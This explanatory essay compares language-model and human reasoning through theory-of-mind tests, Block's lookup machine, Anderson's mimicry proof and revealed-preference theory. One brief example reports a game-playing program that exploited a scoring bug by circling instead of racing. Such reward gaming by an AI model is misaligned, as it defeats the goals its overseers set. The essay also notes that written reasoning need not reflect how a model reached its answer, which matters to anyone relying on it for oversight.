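# Comparing language models' reasoning with human reasoning, and what choices reveal about the process behind them

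## What is being compared, and two meanings of "the same reasoning"

A large language model is a neural network, made of many simple connected units, that produces text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Psychologists and computer scientists now give language models the problems they have long given to people, in logic, arithmetic, probability and everyday social understanding, and on many of these problems the models give the same answers as people. Researchers disagree about whether the models also reason as people do, partly because they disagree about the evidence and partly because "reasoning" has several meanings and "the same reasoning" has at least two.

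### How a language model answers

A model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, punctuation marks and fragments of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of a common program that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces each piece with a number. The model converts each number into a vector, a long list of values that encodes the token's possible meanings, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention adjusts a token's vector based on the surrounding text. The vector for "bat" may start with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, and lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software around it uses those probabilities to pick one token,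 adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, so an answer of a hundred tokens takes a hundred runs.

Training sets the strengths of the billions of connections between units. In the first and longest stage, the network receives huge quantities of text, mostly from the internet, and a training program adjusts the connections to give a higher probability to the token that came next in the text. This objective is defined without reference to logic or other people's minds. Developers then train the model further on examples of instructions and good responses, and on human raters' preferences between outputs.

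Many current models write text before they answer, called written reasoning, chain of thought or intermediate tokens. This began as a prompting technique. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) recounts that researchers found in 2022 that models made fewer mistakes on simple logic and mathematics problems if the prompt contained worked examples or a request to think step by step. Since OpenAI's o1 model of 2024, developers have trained models to write such text without being asked. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) describes this training as a further round of practice on reasoning problems, with a verifier to help check the results.

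Written reasoning adds text that later tokens depend on, and it lets the network run more times, and so do more computation, before the model gives an answer. Neither effect requires the text to be a true account of how the model reached that answer. Outsiders also often cannot inspect the full text. OpenAI has withheld the raw chains of thought of its reasoning models since 2024, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic follow the same policy.

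The system being tested is sometimes more than a neural network. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the bare model from the model plus its "harness", the ordinary code that builds its prompts, stores its notes, calls other programs and checks its results. The model may have abilities with the harness that it lacks without it, much as a person can do sums with a notebook that they cannot do unaided. A comparison with people must therefore specify which of the two systems was tested and whether the people had pencil and paper.

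### What "reasoning" refers to

"Reasoning" has no single agreed definition. Two senses are in common use, and authors slide between them.

In the first sense, reasoning is the mental process of moving from evidence or premises to a conclusion. Definitions differ on how orderly the process must be. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) defines reasoning broadly as drawing conclusions and making decisions from available knowledge. That covers formal reasoning, which manipulates symbols by explicit rules, and informal reasoning, which includes quick, intuitive social judgements, even biased ones. Narrower definitions require reasoning to be logical and systematic, which would exclude much of people's everyday thinking.

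The second sense of "reasoning" refers to the format of a model's output. Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, traces how researchers in language processing came to say that a model "reasons" when it writes out intermediate steps. A "reasoning model" in this sense is one that developers have trained to write out such steps, whatever process produces them.

Højer would drop the word for language models and speak of inference, in the statistician's sense of passing from sample data to a generalisation. The proposal comes with some mathematics. Write the model as a function κ that takes a context x and returns a probability distribution over the next token, κ(· | x). Two properties would then stand in for logical consistency:

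- Rewriting the context in a way that preserves its logic should barely change the output. The distance between κ(· | x) and κ(· | t(x)) should be at most some small ε for every such rewriting t.
- Where a rule of logic leads from x to a conclusion y, the model should give y a probability of at least 1 − δ, for some small δ.

The numbers ε and δ measure how far a model falls short of the two properties. They are useful because they don't rely on psychological terms. Next-token training enforces neither property, and Højer concludes that whatever logic a model displays comes from regularities in its data. This conclusion about process is weaker than it looks, because any system with a bounded input and probabilistic outputs fits the description κ, whatever goes on inside it. Højer accepts that the measures would show only how stable κ is.

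There is no more agreement about what human reasoning is. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) reviews three traditions in cognitive science. One treats thinking as computation over an internal language whose symbols combine by rules. Another holds that people build and manipulate mental models, which are small simulations of the situation described. This would explain why the content of an argument affects how people judge its logic. A third describes reasoning as probabilistic inference under uncertainty. Anyone who calls a model's reasoning human-like has to say which of these accounts they mean.

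### Theory of mind and the story of Sally and Anne

Much of the debate has centred on theory of mind, the ability to track what other people believe, know, want and intend, and to use this to explain or predict what they do. The usual test is the false-belief task, which the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983 to find out at what age children understand that others can be mistaken. Its best-known version dates from 1985, when Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith used it with autistic children.

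Saxe (2008) describes a story in which Sally puts her ball in a brown basket and goes outside. While she is away, Anne moves the ball to a green box. Sally then comes back to get her ball. When asked where Sally will look, five-year-olds say the basket, but three-year-olds consistently say the green box, where the ball really is.

Leslie (2000) points out that the right answer depends on both Sally's desire for the ball and her belief about where it is, which Anne's action has made false. If Sally's belief were true, a child could answer correctly by reporting where the ball is, without thinking about Sally at all. Because her belief is false, that report is the wrong answer, so the task can distinguish a child who considers Sally's belief from one who only reports the ball's location.

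Even a child who knows what Sally thinks may fail the task, because passing also takes the self-control not to point at the ball. In 1990 Debbie Zaitchik devised a control for such explanations. Sally takes a Polaroid of the ball in the basket, Anne moves the ball, and the child has to say where the ball will be in the picture. This takes about the same memory and self-control but doesn't involve anyone's beliefs. Autistic children passed the photograph task and failed the belief task, which made a general difficulty with the format a less likely explanation for their failure.

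The task was easy to adapt to language models because the story fits in a paragraph, it has one correct answer, and decades of results from children are available for comparison. A test of this kind also works on any system that can return an answer, including commercial models whose internals outsiders cannot see. A less defensible reason for using it was a habit of shorthand that Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) identify in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*. Passing Sally-Anne came to mean being able to attribute false beliefs, which came to mean having a theory of mind. These inferences are reasonable, though not certain, for children, but each needs its own argument when applied to a machine.

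### Same answers, or the same procedure

Hu and colleagues trace much of the dispute to two questions that researchers have treated as one. A human observer uses some mental procedure f to get from what they observe of another person's actions, A, to a mental state, M, that they attribute to that person. Given the same A, a language model produces an attribution M' through some procedure f'. The first question is whether M' equals M, meaning that the model gives the human answer (behaviour match). The second is whether f' is the same as f, meaning that the model reaches its answer in the way people do (process match).

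Hu and colleagues use f to mean the method itself. This differs from the mathematical sense, in which a function is only its pairing of inputs with outputs, so two methods that agree on every possible input count as the same function.

Suppose a system answers every multiplication problem by looking up the two numbers in a stored table. For problems in the table, its answers match those of a person doing long multiplication, so it can multiply by the first standard but not by the second, or at least not the way that person does. If the system adds an entry each time it gets a problem wrong, its score will rise from one test to the next, but its method won't change. Hu and colleagues point out that people sometimes use lookup tables too. Most adults remember seven times eight rather than working it out, so the human procedure may differ from one problem to the next.

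Their other example is the mirror test. An experimenter puts a red dot on the forehead of an animal or a child and places a mirror in front of it. A subject that touches its own forehead rather than the reflection passes, and is taken to recognise itself. An engineer could program a robot to pass by touching its forehead whenever its sensors register a red dot, but this would not show that the robot recognises itself. The test can still be evidence of self-recognition in children, who have no such rule installed. What a test score is evidence for depends on how the subject could plausibly have passed.

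A claim that a language model "has" theory of mind can therefore mean three things. The weakest is that its answers match people's. A stronger claim is that its procedure matches too. The strongest is that the shared procedure is theory-like, meaning that the reasoner has a model of how beliefs and desires cause actions and uses it to infer the belief from the action.

Hu and colleagues use this distinction to sort the published findings. Positive claims, such as those that Kosinski and Strachan and colleagues made in 2024 from GPT-4's scores, mostly concern behaviour. Negative claims mostly concern computation. The researchers who make them alter the stories slightly, find that the models make mistakes, and infer that the earlier successes came from some method that people do not use. Both kinds of claim can be true, because a model can give the same answers as people to the standard stories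 but reach them by a different method.

The diagnosis holds up, but the critics' altered stories are still behavioural tests, since they record only answers. They can provide evidence about process because, if a model and a person share a procedure, their answers should agree on new inputs as well as old ones. A disagreement therefore counts against a process match. Agreement is much weaker evidence for one, and there are formal proofs of how much it leaves open. Disagreement counts only if the test was fair. Psychologists distinguish competence, what a system is able to do, from performance, what it does under particular conditions. A child who misunderstands the question fails for reasons unrelated to theory of mind, and a model may likewise fail because of a prompt's format.

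The distinction also applies to mathematics. When an OpenAI model solved a famous open problem in geometry in May 2026, nobody disputed the result. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that "the model is reasoning like a human would", which is a claim of process match. A correct proof is compatible with both his view and that of Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, who holds that such models work by "approximate retrieval" from their training data, something between pattern matching and reasoning.

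### Levels of description

Cognitive science has an older scheme for separating such questions. David Marr, who studied vision, argued in 1982 that a full account of any information-processing system needs three levels. The computational level describes what problem the system solves and why. The algorithmic level describes the procedure and the internal representations it works on. The implementation level describes the physical machinery. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, illustrate the scheme with bird flight. Aerodynamics sets the problem, different species solve it with different patterns of flapping and soaring, and muscles, bones and feathers carry out the solution. For the Sally-Anne story, the levels are roughly as follows.

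| Level | In a person | In a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | Predict what others will do, given what they want and believe | Predict the next token; after further training, give answers that raters or checkers reward |
| Algorithmic | Disputed among psychologists | Learned in training, and largely unknown |
| Implementation | Neurons | Artificial units and their weights, running on computer chips |

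Nobody claims that models and people match at the implementation level. Whether they match at the computational level depends on how one describes the problem. People and models share the task "say where Sally will look", but different pressures shaped them. Ku and colleagues use the training objective to predict where models will behave oddly, for instance by doing worse when the correct answer is an unusual piece of text. A match in behaviour is a weaker claim than a match at the computational level, because it concerns only the answers, not why the system gives them.

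The main dispute is about process match, which belongs to the algorithmic level. Some of what happens at that level is unknown, even though engineers wrote the software. Keller and Eisenmann note that every step from input to output is a defined series of matrix multiplications on well-understood hardware. But nobody can tell from a complete list of those multiplications whether the network keeps a record of where Sally thinks the ball is, separate from its record of where the ball is. The levels also blur in neural networks, as Ku and colleagues concede, because the weights hold both the procedure and the machinery.

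A person's reasoning and a model's can match at one level of description and differ at a more detailed one. Both might keep separate records of Sally's belief and the ball's location, yet build and consult those records in entirely different ways. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear what it would take for activity spread across a network to be "the same" as a procedure that psychologists write down in symbols.

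The human side of the comparison is also unsettled. van Duijn and colleagues describe three accounts of how people pass false-belief tasks. On the first, people apply a folk theory of how minds work; on the second, they simulate, imagining themselves in the other person's place; on the third, they do both, simulating for quick judgements and using the theory for slow ones. Children also develop this ability through play, shared attention and conversation, whereas models acquire it almost entirely from text and need several orders of magnitude more language than children do. This difference makes a shared procedure less likely but does not rule it out, since different ways of learning can produce the same method. Until psychologists agree on f, a finding about f' can show only that a model's procedure resembles one candidate account of human reasoning, which may turn out to be wrong.

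## Formal results on what choices reveal about the process behind them

A record of a system's answers, however long, may fit several incompatible accounts of how the system produced them. Philosophers call this underdetermination. Further testing can resolve some cases but not others.

### A machine that looks up its replies

The best-known example comes from the philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), which argues against the idea that passing the Turing test amounts to being intelligent. In that test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Block first gave the idea the strongest form he could, in which a system has conversational intelligence if it can reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks, including remarks that no judge happens to make.

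He then imagined a conversation limited to one hour. Nobody can type more than a certain number of sentences in an hour, and English has a finite number of words, so the number of possible conversations is enormous but finite. A team of programmers with unlimited time and money writes out every conversation in which one party's contributions are sensible, perhaps by deciding each time what Block's Aunt Bertha would say, and stores the list in the machine. When the judge types sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the judge types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and prints its fourth sentence. It repeats this until the hour is up.

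This machine meets the strengthened definition, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers thought of every reply in advance. He compares it to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves to the other board. The man looks like a genius to anyone who doesn't know his method. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

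One objection is that any machine's intelligence would then belong to its programmers. Block replies that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, just as a child's intelligence is the child's even if the parents did much to produce it. But if the lookup machine makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of that pun for that conversation. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, argues instead that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner process.

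Block allows that intelligent systems may work differently from people. He imagines Martians who behave like us but whose minds process information differently, and says it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent. His argument rules out certain processes, such as looking up stored replies, but allows many others. By this standard, evidence that a language model reasons differently from a person would not show that it lacks intelligence.

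Nobody could build Block's machine, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ different sequences of twenty words, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. The example proves that the right behaviour does not logically guarantee any particular process, but it does not make lookup a likely explanation of a real system's conversation. A language model has far too little storage for Block's table, and this limit is evidence about its process that a transcript would not reveal. However, a table of answers to a few hundred well-known test questions would fit easily, so success on a short standard test is weaker evidence against lookup than success in open-ended conversation.

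### Weak and strong equivalence

Cognitive scientists distinguish weak from strong equivalence. Zenon Pylyshyn (1988), in *Rules and Representations*, calls two mechanisms weakly equivalent if they produce the same output for every input, and strongly equivalent if they also produce it by the same steps.

The philosopher David Buller defines strong equivalence more exactly in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*. Two procedures are strongly equivalent if they are weakly equivalent and their intermediate states can be paired one to one. Whenever one procedure goes from state S₁ to state S₂, the other must go from the state paired with S₁ to the state paired with S₂.

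Buller illustrates the difference with an example from another philosopher, Owen Flanagan. A computer returns 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for the inputs 1 to 5, and 126 for the input 6. Someone who stopped at 5 would think that the computer repeats its input. The sixth result refutes this and suggests a formula:

(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n

The formula correctly predicts 727 for the input 7 and 2,528 for the input 8. The programmer then explains that the computer's last step is to work out 2n − n and add the result, rather than adding n directly. The two procedures have different intermediate steps, but they give the same output for every input because 2n − n always equals n. Testing more inputs was enough to refute "repeats its input", but it can't show which of these two procedures the computer uses.

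Flanagan thought both formulas should count as good explanations of what the computer does. Buller objects that they imply the computer goes through different sequences of states, so at most one can be true.

### Pictures, descriptions and Anderson's proof

In the 1970s psychologists disagreed about whether people store mental images as something like pictures or as propositions, which are abstract statements such as "the knight attacks the king". Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that no behavioural experiment could settle the question. A stored representation produces no behaviour until some process operates on it, so an experiment always tests the two together. If a theorist changes the assumed representation, a suitable change in the assumed process can leave every prediction unchanged.

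John Anderson's proof divides the process into three operations. Encoding, E, turns a stimulus S into an internal representation. Transformation, T, turns one representation into another. Decoding, D, turns a representation into a response. With one transformation, the response to S is D(T(E(S))).

Now take a rival theory with a different kind of representation, and let f be a translation from the old kind into the new. The translation must be one-to-one, so that it preserves every distinction, and a computer must be able to run it in both directions. The reverse translation is f⁻¹. The rival theory can then have these operations:

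- E\*(S) = f(E(S)), which encodes the stimulus in the old way and translates the result.
- T\*(x) = f(T(f⁻¹(x))), which translates back, transforms as before and translates again.
- D\*(x) = D(f⁻¹(x)), which translates back and responds as before.

Each f⁻¹ cancels the f before it, so D\*(T\*(E\*(S))) equals D(T(E(S))) for every stimulus. The rival theory also has a matching series of steps. If each step takes as long as its counterpart, the two theories predict the same response times as well as the same answers.

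Anderson applies this to an experiment by Lynn Cooper and Roger Shepard, who showed people tilted letters and asked whether each was normal or a mirror image. People took longer the further the letter was from upright. On a picture theory, the mind holds a grid of filled and empty squares, turns it by a small angle at a time until the letter is upright, and then compares it with a stored letter. In Anderson's rival theory, the mind holds a list of statements about the letter's lines, their lengths and their angles. It changes the recorded angle by a small amount at a time, so bigger turns also take longer. It can do this arithmetic on the angle directly, so it doesn't need to translate the list into a picture and back. Anderson points out that the small rotations of the picture are an assumption, just like the small changes to the recorded angle, which may seem added to fit the data.

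Described at this level, the two models meet Buller's definition of strong equivalence, because their states correspond one to one and their transitions correspond too. They differ in the format of their representations. Anderson has some sympathy with people who feel that the distinction between such models is almost meaningless.

Anderson still sees a use for experiments, because many models make different predictions, and evidence that refutes one model also refutes all its mimics. He also considers criteria other than behaviour. Physiological evidence could in principle settle the question, though he doubted in 1978 that any was close to doing so. A general preference for good design would not have settled it, because parsimony and efficiency favour different answers. Parsimony favours a single format for words and pictures, since one set of psychological laws could then cover both. Efficiency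 favours several, since well-designed computer systems tend to have special formats for different kinds of information, and Anderson finds it plausible that the mind has three such formats.

### What critics, response times and errors add

Frederick Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that the theorem does not support Anderson's conclusions. He denied that a reversible translation connects the states of the rival theories, and he argued that a difference in representation can make performance qualitatively different. The objection is valid wherever one format discards information that another keeps. For example, the statement "a cat is on a mat" fits many pictures, so nobody could recover the original picture from it. A mind that stored only the statement would confuse scenes that a mind with the picture could tell apart. Anderson's condition that f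 preserve all distinctions already excludes such pairs. The remaining dispute is about how many real theories satisfy that condition.

Pylyshyn's objection is more philosophical. A claim about inner process can be true or false even if nobody yet knows how to test it, and someone may later find a suitable experiment. Psychologists also have reasons to prefer one theory over another when both predict the same data. For example, two theories might predict the same response times, one by using an equation and the other by counting the operations performed. Pylyshyn says that psychologists would prefer the second, and he is surely right. But this preference is about what makes a good explanation, and Anderson had allowed that considerations beyond behaviour could count. The objection therefore weakens Anderson's pessimism more than it weakens his proof.

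Response times can still rule out many possible procedures. In an experiment that Saul Sternberg published in 1966, people saw a list of one to six digits, then, two seconds later, a single digit, and had to say whether it was on the list. They could have compared it with all the stored digits at once, gone through the list until they found a match, or gone through the whole list regardless. All three procedures give the same answers. Sternberg found that response times rose with the length of the list, which counts against a simultaneous comparison that takes the same time for any list. The digit's position in the list didn't affect response times, which counts against stopping at a match. The results suggested, surprisingly, that people search the whole list even after they have found the digit. Buller cites this as a reason not to assume that the brain uses the simplest procedure available.

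Errors can distinguish procedures in a similar way. In the 1960s the psychologist R. Conrad showed people written letters and found that they later confused letters that sound alike, which suggests that they had stored the sounds rather than the shapes. Two people, or a person and a language model, may get the same score on a test but make quite different mistakes.

These inferences also need assumptions. A response that takes longer may involve more steps or just slower ones. Buller argues that timing can favour one computational theory over another only if each type of computational state corresponds to a type of brain state, so mental procedures have to be studied together with the brain. Sternberg's data could also be explained by a simultaneous comparison that slows down with longer lists because the digits share a limited capacity. Anderson mentions whether processing is serial or parallel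 as another question that behaviour may be unable to settle.

The pattern in response times may also come from what people know about the task. Stephen Kosslyn asked people to memorise a map, picture it, concentrate on one place and press a button when they could "see" another. They took longer when the places were further apart, and many researchers concluded that mental images have something like spatial extent. Pylyshyn, in *What is Cognitive Science?*, describes a version in which people imagined a light going off at one place and coming on at another, and distance had no effect. People in the original experiment may have been reproducing the time it takes to scan a real map.

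Pylyshyn makes the same point with an imaginary sealed box that emits electrical pulses. A double pulse nearly always comes before a single one, except after a certain sequence of long and short pulses, when the order is reversed. An engineer could easily build a model that reproduces this pattern and learn almost nothing about the box. The box is transmitting English in Morse code, where a single pulse stands for E and a double pulse for I, and the pattern comes from the spelling rule "i before e except after c". If the box transmitted French or German, the pattern would disappear even though the wiring was the same.

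### Revealed preference

Economists also have to work back from behaviour, inferring what people prefer from what they buy. Under the theory of revealed preference, which Paul Samuelson developed in the 1930s and 1940s, a shopper who buys coffee when tea was available and affordable reveals a preference for coffee over tea. The theory makes predictions that can fail. If the same shopper buys tea the next day at the same prices, the two choices conflict with a fixed, strict preference.

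However, inferring people's preferences from their purchases assumes that they choose what they prefer. This is often a good approximation, but a chess player who overlooks a winning move has not revealed a wish to lose. Behavioural economists have found that people also depart from rational choice in systematic ways.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what choices reveal without any assumption about rationality. Their question comes from inverse reinforcement learning, a field in which researchers write programs that watch a person's behaviour and infer what the person is trying to achieve. They define three things:

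- A policy, π, specifies which action an agent takes in each situation.
- A reward function, R, gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. It represents what the agent wants.
- A planner, p, takes a reward function and returns a policy. It represents how the agent gets from wants to actions, including any biases and mistakes.

Armstrong and Mindermann model an agent as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a planner that maps reward functions to policies. The pair is compatible with the agent's behaviour if p(R) = π, where π is the agent's actual policy. They assume that the observer already knows π and so can predict every choice the agent will ever make. The observer's task is to split π into p and R.

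Their Theorem 1 implies that the observer cannot do this from π alone. For any policy π and any reward function R, there is some planner p for which p(R) = π. One such planner returns π whatever reward it receives. The theorem also shows that for any planner and any policy it can produce, some reward function leads it to produce that policy. Choices alone therefore rule out no reward functions, and they rule out only the planners that could never produce those choices.

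Similarly, someone who knows only that two numbers multiply to 12 cannot tell what either number is, but could work out one if told the other.

### An agent that always holds fire

Suppose an agent controls a weapon, and its sensors either report an attack or do not. The agent can fire or hold fire in either case, and it always holds fire. Many explanations fit this behavior, including these three.

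| Planner | Reward for holding | Reward for firing | Choice if there is an attack | Choice if there is no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Hold | Hold |
| Picks the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Hold | Hold |
| Ignores the reward and holds | 0 | 0 | Hold | Hold |

The agent in the top row prefers to hold fire and does what it prefers. The agent in the middle row prefers to fire, because 0 is more than −1, but its planner always picks the action the agent likes least. The agent in the bottom row has no preference and follows a fixed rule. An observer who sees only the choices cannot tell whether the agent is peaceful, perverse or indifferent. The planner in the bottom row would hold fire whatever the reward for firing, and the proof of Theorem 1 uses this planner.

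Observing the agent in more situations does not help. Suppose that in a third situation a commander orders the agent to fire, and it fires. All three explanations still fit if the top row adds a reward of 1 for obeying the order, the middle row adds a reward of −1 for obeying it, and the fixed rule gets an extra clause. The theorem covers this case because π already includes every situation.

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning already knew of other, less serious ambiguities. Doubling every reward, for example, does not change the agent's preferences. Different reward functions may also make the same action best in one environment, but if the agent always acts optimally, watching it in enough different environments can distinguish them. The ambiguity in the table remains because the observer does not know how good the agent is at getting what it wants.

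When a machine acts on a person's behalf, Armstrong and Mindermann measure the potential harm by regret, the difference between the reward its policy earns and the most that any policy could have earned. Adapting a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, they show that for any policy the machine follows, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half of the largest regret possible. So if the machine has no information about what the person wants, it cannot choose a policy that is safe for every possible reward function.

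### Why the simplest explanation does not settle it

When several theories fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. It seems to apply here, because an agent that wants to fire and always does the opposite looks needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann make the principle exact with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object.

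If a planner and reward are compatible with a policy π, applying the planner to the reward gives π, so the pair cannot be much simpler than π. A short program can turn any policy into each of the three explanations in the table, for example by giving a reward of 1 to whatever action the policy takes. These degenerate explanations, which do little more than restate the behaviour, are therefore among the simplest compatible pairs.

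Simplicity also cannot separate a sensible explanation from its opposite. For any compatible pair (p, R), including the true one, let −R be the reward function with every sign reversed, and let −p be the planner that reverses the signs of its input before applying p. The two reversals cancel, so −p(−R) = p(R) = π. The opposite pair therefore fits the behaviour equally well and takes only a few more symbols to describe.

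These results depend on the language used to write the programs. A contrived language might represent the true pair with a single symbol and require a very long program for every alternative. The proofs apply to languages that can express a few basic operations briefly, such as reversing a sign or picking the highest number. Most ordinary programming languages can do this, but there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language.

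Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation people would endorse is more complex than the degenerate ones, so that Occam's razor would favour the wrong answer. They argue that a realistic account of a person has to say how strong each bias is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would need numbers for this and for hundreds of other biases. It would also have to settle what counts as rational, and people disagree about that with each other and sometimes with their own earlier answers. The conjecture is plausible, but the main negative result does not depend on it, because even if the true explanation were as simple as any other, its opposite would be about equally simple.

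Taking account of running time makes no difference either. A planner that ignores rewards needs no more time than the policy it copies.

### Which assumptions matter, and why people still infer motives

Theorem 1 is easy to prove because it allows any function from rewards to policies to count as a planner, including functions that no one would expect a mind to implement. Probability theory shows where this freedom enters. To calculate how probable the observed policy is if the agent has reward R, an observer has to add up over all the possible planners:

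P(π | R) = Σₚ P(π | R, p) P(p)

The last term, P(p), is the probability of each planner before the observer has seen any behaviour. The theorem doesn't specify it, and the sum can't be calculated without it. An observer who supplies it may be able to learn a lot about R from behaviour. Revealed preference supplies it by assuming that the agent is certain to choose rationally. Much of inverse reinforcement learning assumes "noisy" rationality, where the agent makes random mistakes but chooses better actions more often. That assumption fails if the mistakes are systematic. For example, someone who keeps giving in to a temptation that they regret would look like someone who values it highly.

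Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions because they include a view of what reasonable behaviour is. People clearly have such assumptions, since they constantly judge each other's motives and often agree. If the theorem also applies to human observers, people must share assumptions they did not get from observation alone.

People can agree about someone's motives and still be wrong. A better sign of success is that attributing motives helps people predict what others will do next. The theorem does not address prediction, because it assumes the observer knows the complete policy. In real life an observer has seen only a small part of someone's policy and has to guess the rest. The planner that ignores rewards is a copy of the policy, so an observer can't use it to predict the parts they have not seen. But they can predict behaviour in new situations from a motive, if they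 also assume that the person is fairly competent. For example, a colleague who is looking for coffee will probably try the kitchen and then the café across the road.

Prediction still does not exclude the opposite pair, since a colleague who wanted to avoid coffee and always did the reverse of what she wanted would go to the same places. People reject that explanation because they assume that others generally act on their desires. They have some evidence for this from their own case, because they know something of what they want apart from what they do, and they assume other people are built much like them. They cannot extend this reasoning to a language model with the same confidence.

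### Evidence that goes beyond choices

Anderson's proof starts from a record of stimuli, responses and times, and Armstrong and Mindermann's starts from a policy. Neither includes evidence about how a system developed or what happens inside it, so such evidence can favour one explanation over another when behaviour alone cannot.

Interventions are the most direct kind, if they change the right thing. Offering the agent with the weapon a bonus for firing would only create another situation, and its response would be another part of π. Suppose instead that an engineer can change the reward stored inside the agent. If the engineer sets it to 1 for firing and 0 for holding, the planner that maximises reward will fire and the other two will hold. If the values are swapped, only the planner that minimises reward will fire. Together, the two changes distinguish all three planners. Researchers can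 intervene in language models in a similar general way, by altering a network's internal activity and running it again. But the engineer has to know which of the agent's internal quantities is the reward, and these quantities are not labelled in a trained network.

Training history is useful for a different reason. It changes how probable each explanation is to begin with. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a program that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. It crashed round in circles instead of finishing the course, and a bug gave it a high score for this. From the behaviour alone, an observer might think the program was trying to win the race and was very bad at it. Knowing that training rewarded the score makes it much more likely that the program was good at collecting points. The history does not prove this, since a system may learn something other than what its training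 rewarded. In Block's example the history is decisive, because the programmers wrote every reply.

Measurements inside a system can show which procedure it uses. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker hand. Alice has a full house that only one, unlikely hand would beat, but Bob has been betting with great confidence. She calls, matching his bet so that they compare cards. She may want to win the money and have calculated from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the stronger hand. Her call fits both explanations, but if Alice were a computer program, its code could distinguish them. In the first case, the program would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above one half. In the second, it would estimate that chance from Bob's behaviour and call if it was below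 one half.

Reading the code works only if a variable labelled "chance of winning" represents the chance of winning. The program would run the same even if a programmer had given that variable a misleading name. Brains and neural networks have no labels, so researchers have to find out by experiment what each pattern of activity represents.

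## Arguments over describing models in human terms

Most people who use a language model know nothing about its internal activity, but they readily say that it knows, thinks or wants something. Decades before language models existed, philosophers were arguing about whether behaviour alone can justify such words.

### Judging minds by behaviour

Turing (1950), in *Computing machinery and intelligence*, found the question "Can machines think?" too unclear to answer. He replaced it with the Turing test, which Block's lookup machine could pass. One objection was that a machine might pass without having any thoughts. He replied that the same doubt applies to other people, because the only way to be certain that someone thinks is to be that person. People usually follow "the polite convention that everyone thinks", and he expected most of his critics to accept the test rather than doubt that other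 people have minds.

This is a good reply to anyone who demands certainty about machines but not about people. However, the convention depends on people being built much alike as well as on conversation. People rely on the same likeness when they judge each other's motives, and a language model lacks it. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that Turing did not treat passing his test as logically sufficient for thought.

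Kosinski (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, uses the convention to argue that it is largely meaningless in practice to ask whether a machine has theory of mind or only behaves as if it does. That may be true for a user who only wants good replies to familiar questions. The difference matters more to someone who needs to predict what a model will do in an unfamiliar situation, where two processes that have always given the same answers may give different ones.

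The philosopher Daniel Dennett went further than the polite convention. His "intentional stance" is a strategy of predicting what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Someone playing a chess program can't follow its calculations, but can predict that it will take an undefended queen because it "wants" to win. Dennett thought that if this strategy predicts a system's behaviour reliably and in detail, the system has beliefs in the only sense that matters.

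Anyone can check whether treating a model as a believer predicts its behaviour. If the predictions succeed, concluding that the model has beliefs still requires accepting Dennett's account of belief. Even on that account, a model could have beliefs just because its behaviour matches a human's, so saying it has them leaves open whether its underlying process matches too.

### The Chinese Room and its neurons

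John Searle's Chinese Room is the best-known argument against judging minds by behaviour. A man who speaks only English sits in a room with a book of instructions. People outside pass him questions in Chinese, and he follows the instructions to choose which characters to pass back, going only by their shapes. His replies are so good that the people outside think he is fluent, but he understands no Chinese. Searle concludes in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980) that running a program is never enough by itself to produce intentionality, the property thoughts have of being about things.

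Defenders of machine understanding often answer with the systems reply, which says that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the instructions, and that the whole system understands Chinese. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* recounts, Searle responded by having the man memorise everything and do the work in his head. Searle argued that the man would then be the whole system and still wouldn't understand Chinese.

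The thought experiment shows that someone can follow instructions for producing good replies without understanding the replies. To reach a conclusion about the whole system, Searle has to assume that if the man doesn't understand Chinese, nothing inside him does either. Supporters of the systems reply deny this, and they can point out that a person's brain does a lot that the person is unaware of. They have shown that the man's ignorance doesn't settle whether the system understands Chinese, but they haven't shown that it does.

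Searle also argues that any mechanism capable of intentionality must have causal powers equal to the brain's. He allows that a machine could have these powers, but not just by running the right program. His conclusion would apply even to a program that copied human thought step by step. The Chinese Room is therefore no evidence that a language model's procedure differs from a person's, since Searle would deny that the model understands in either case.

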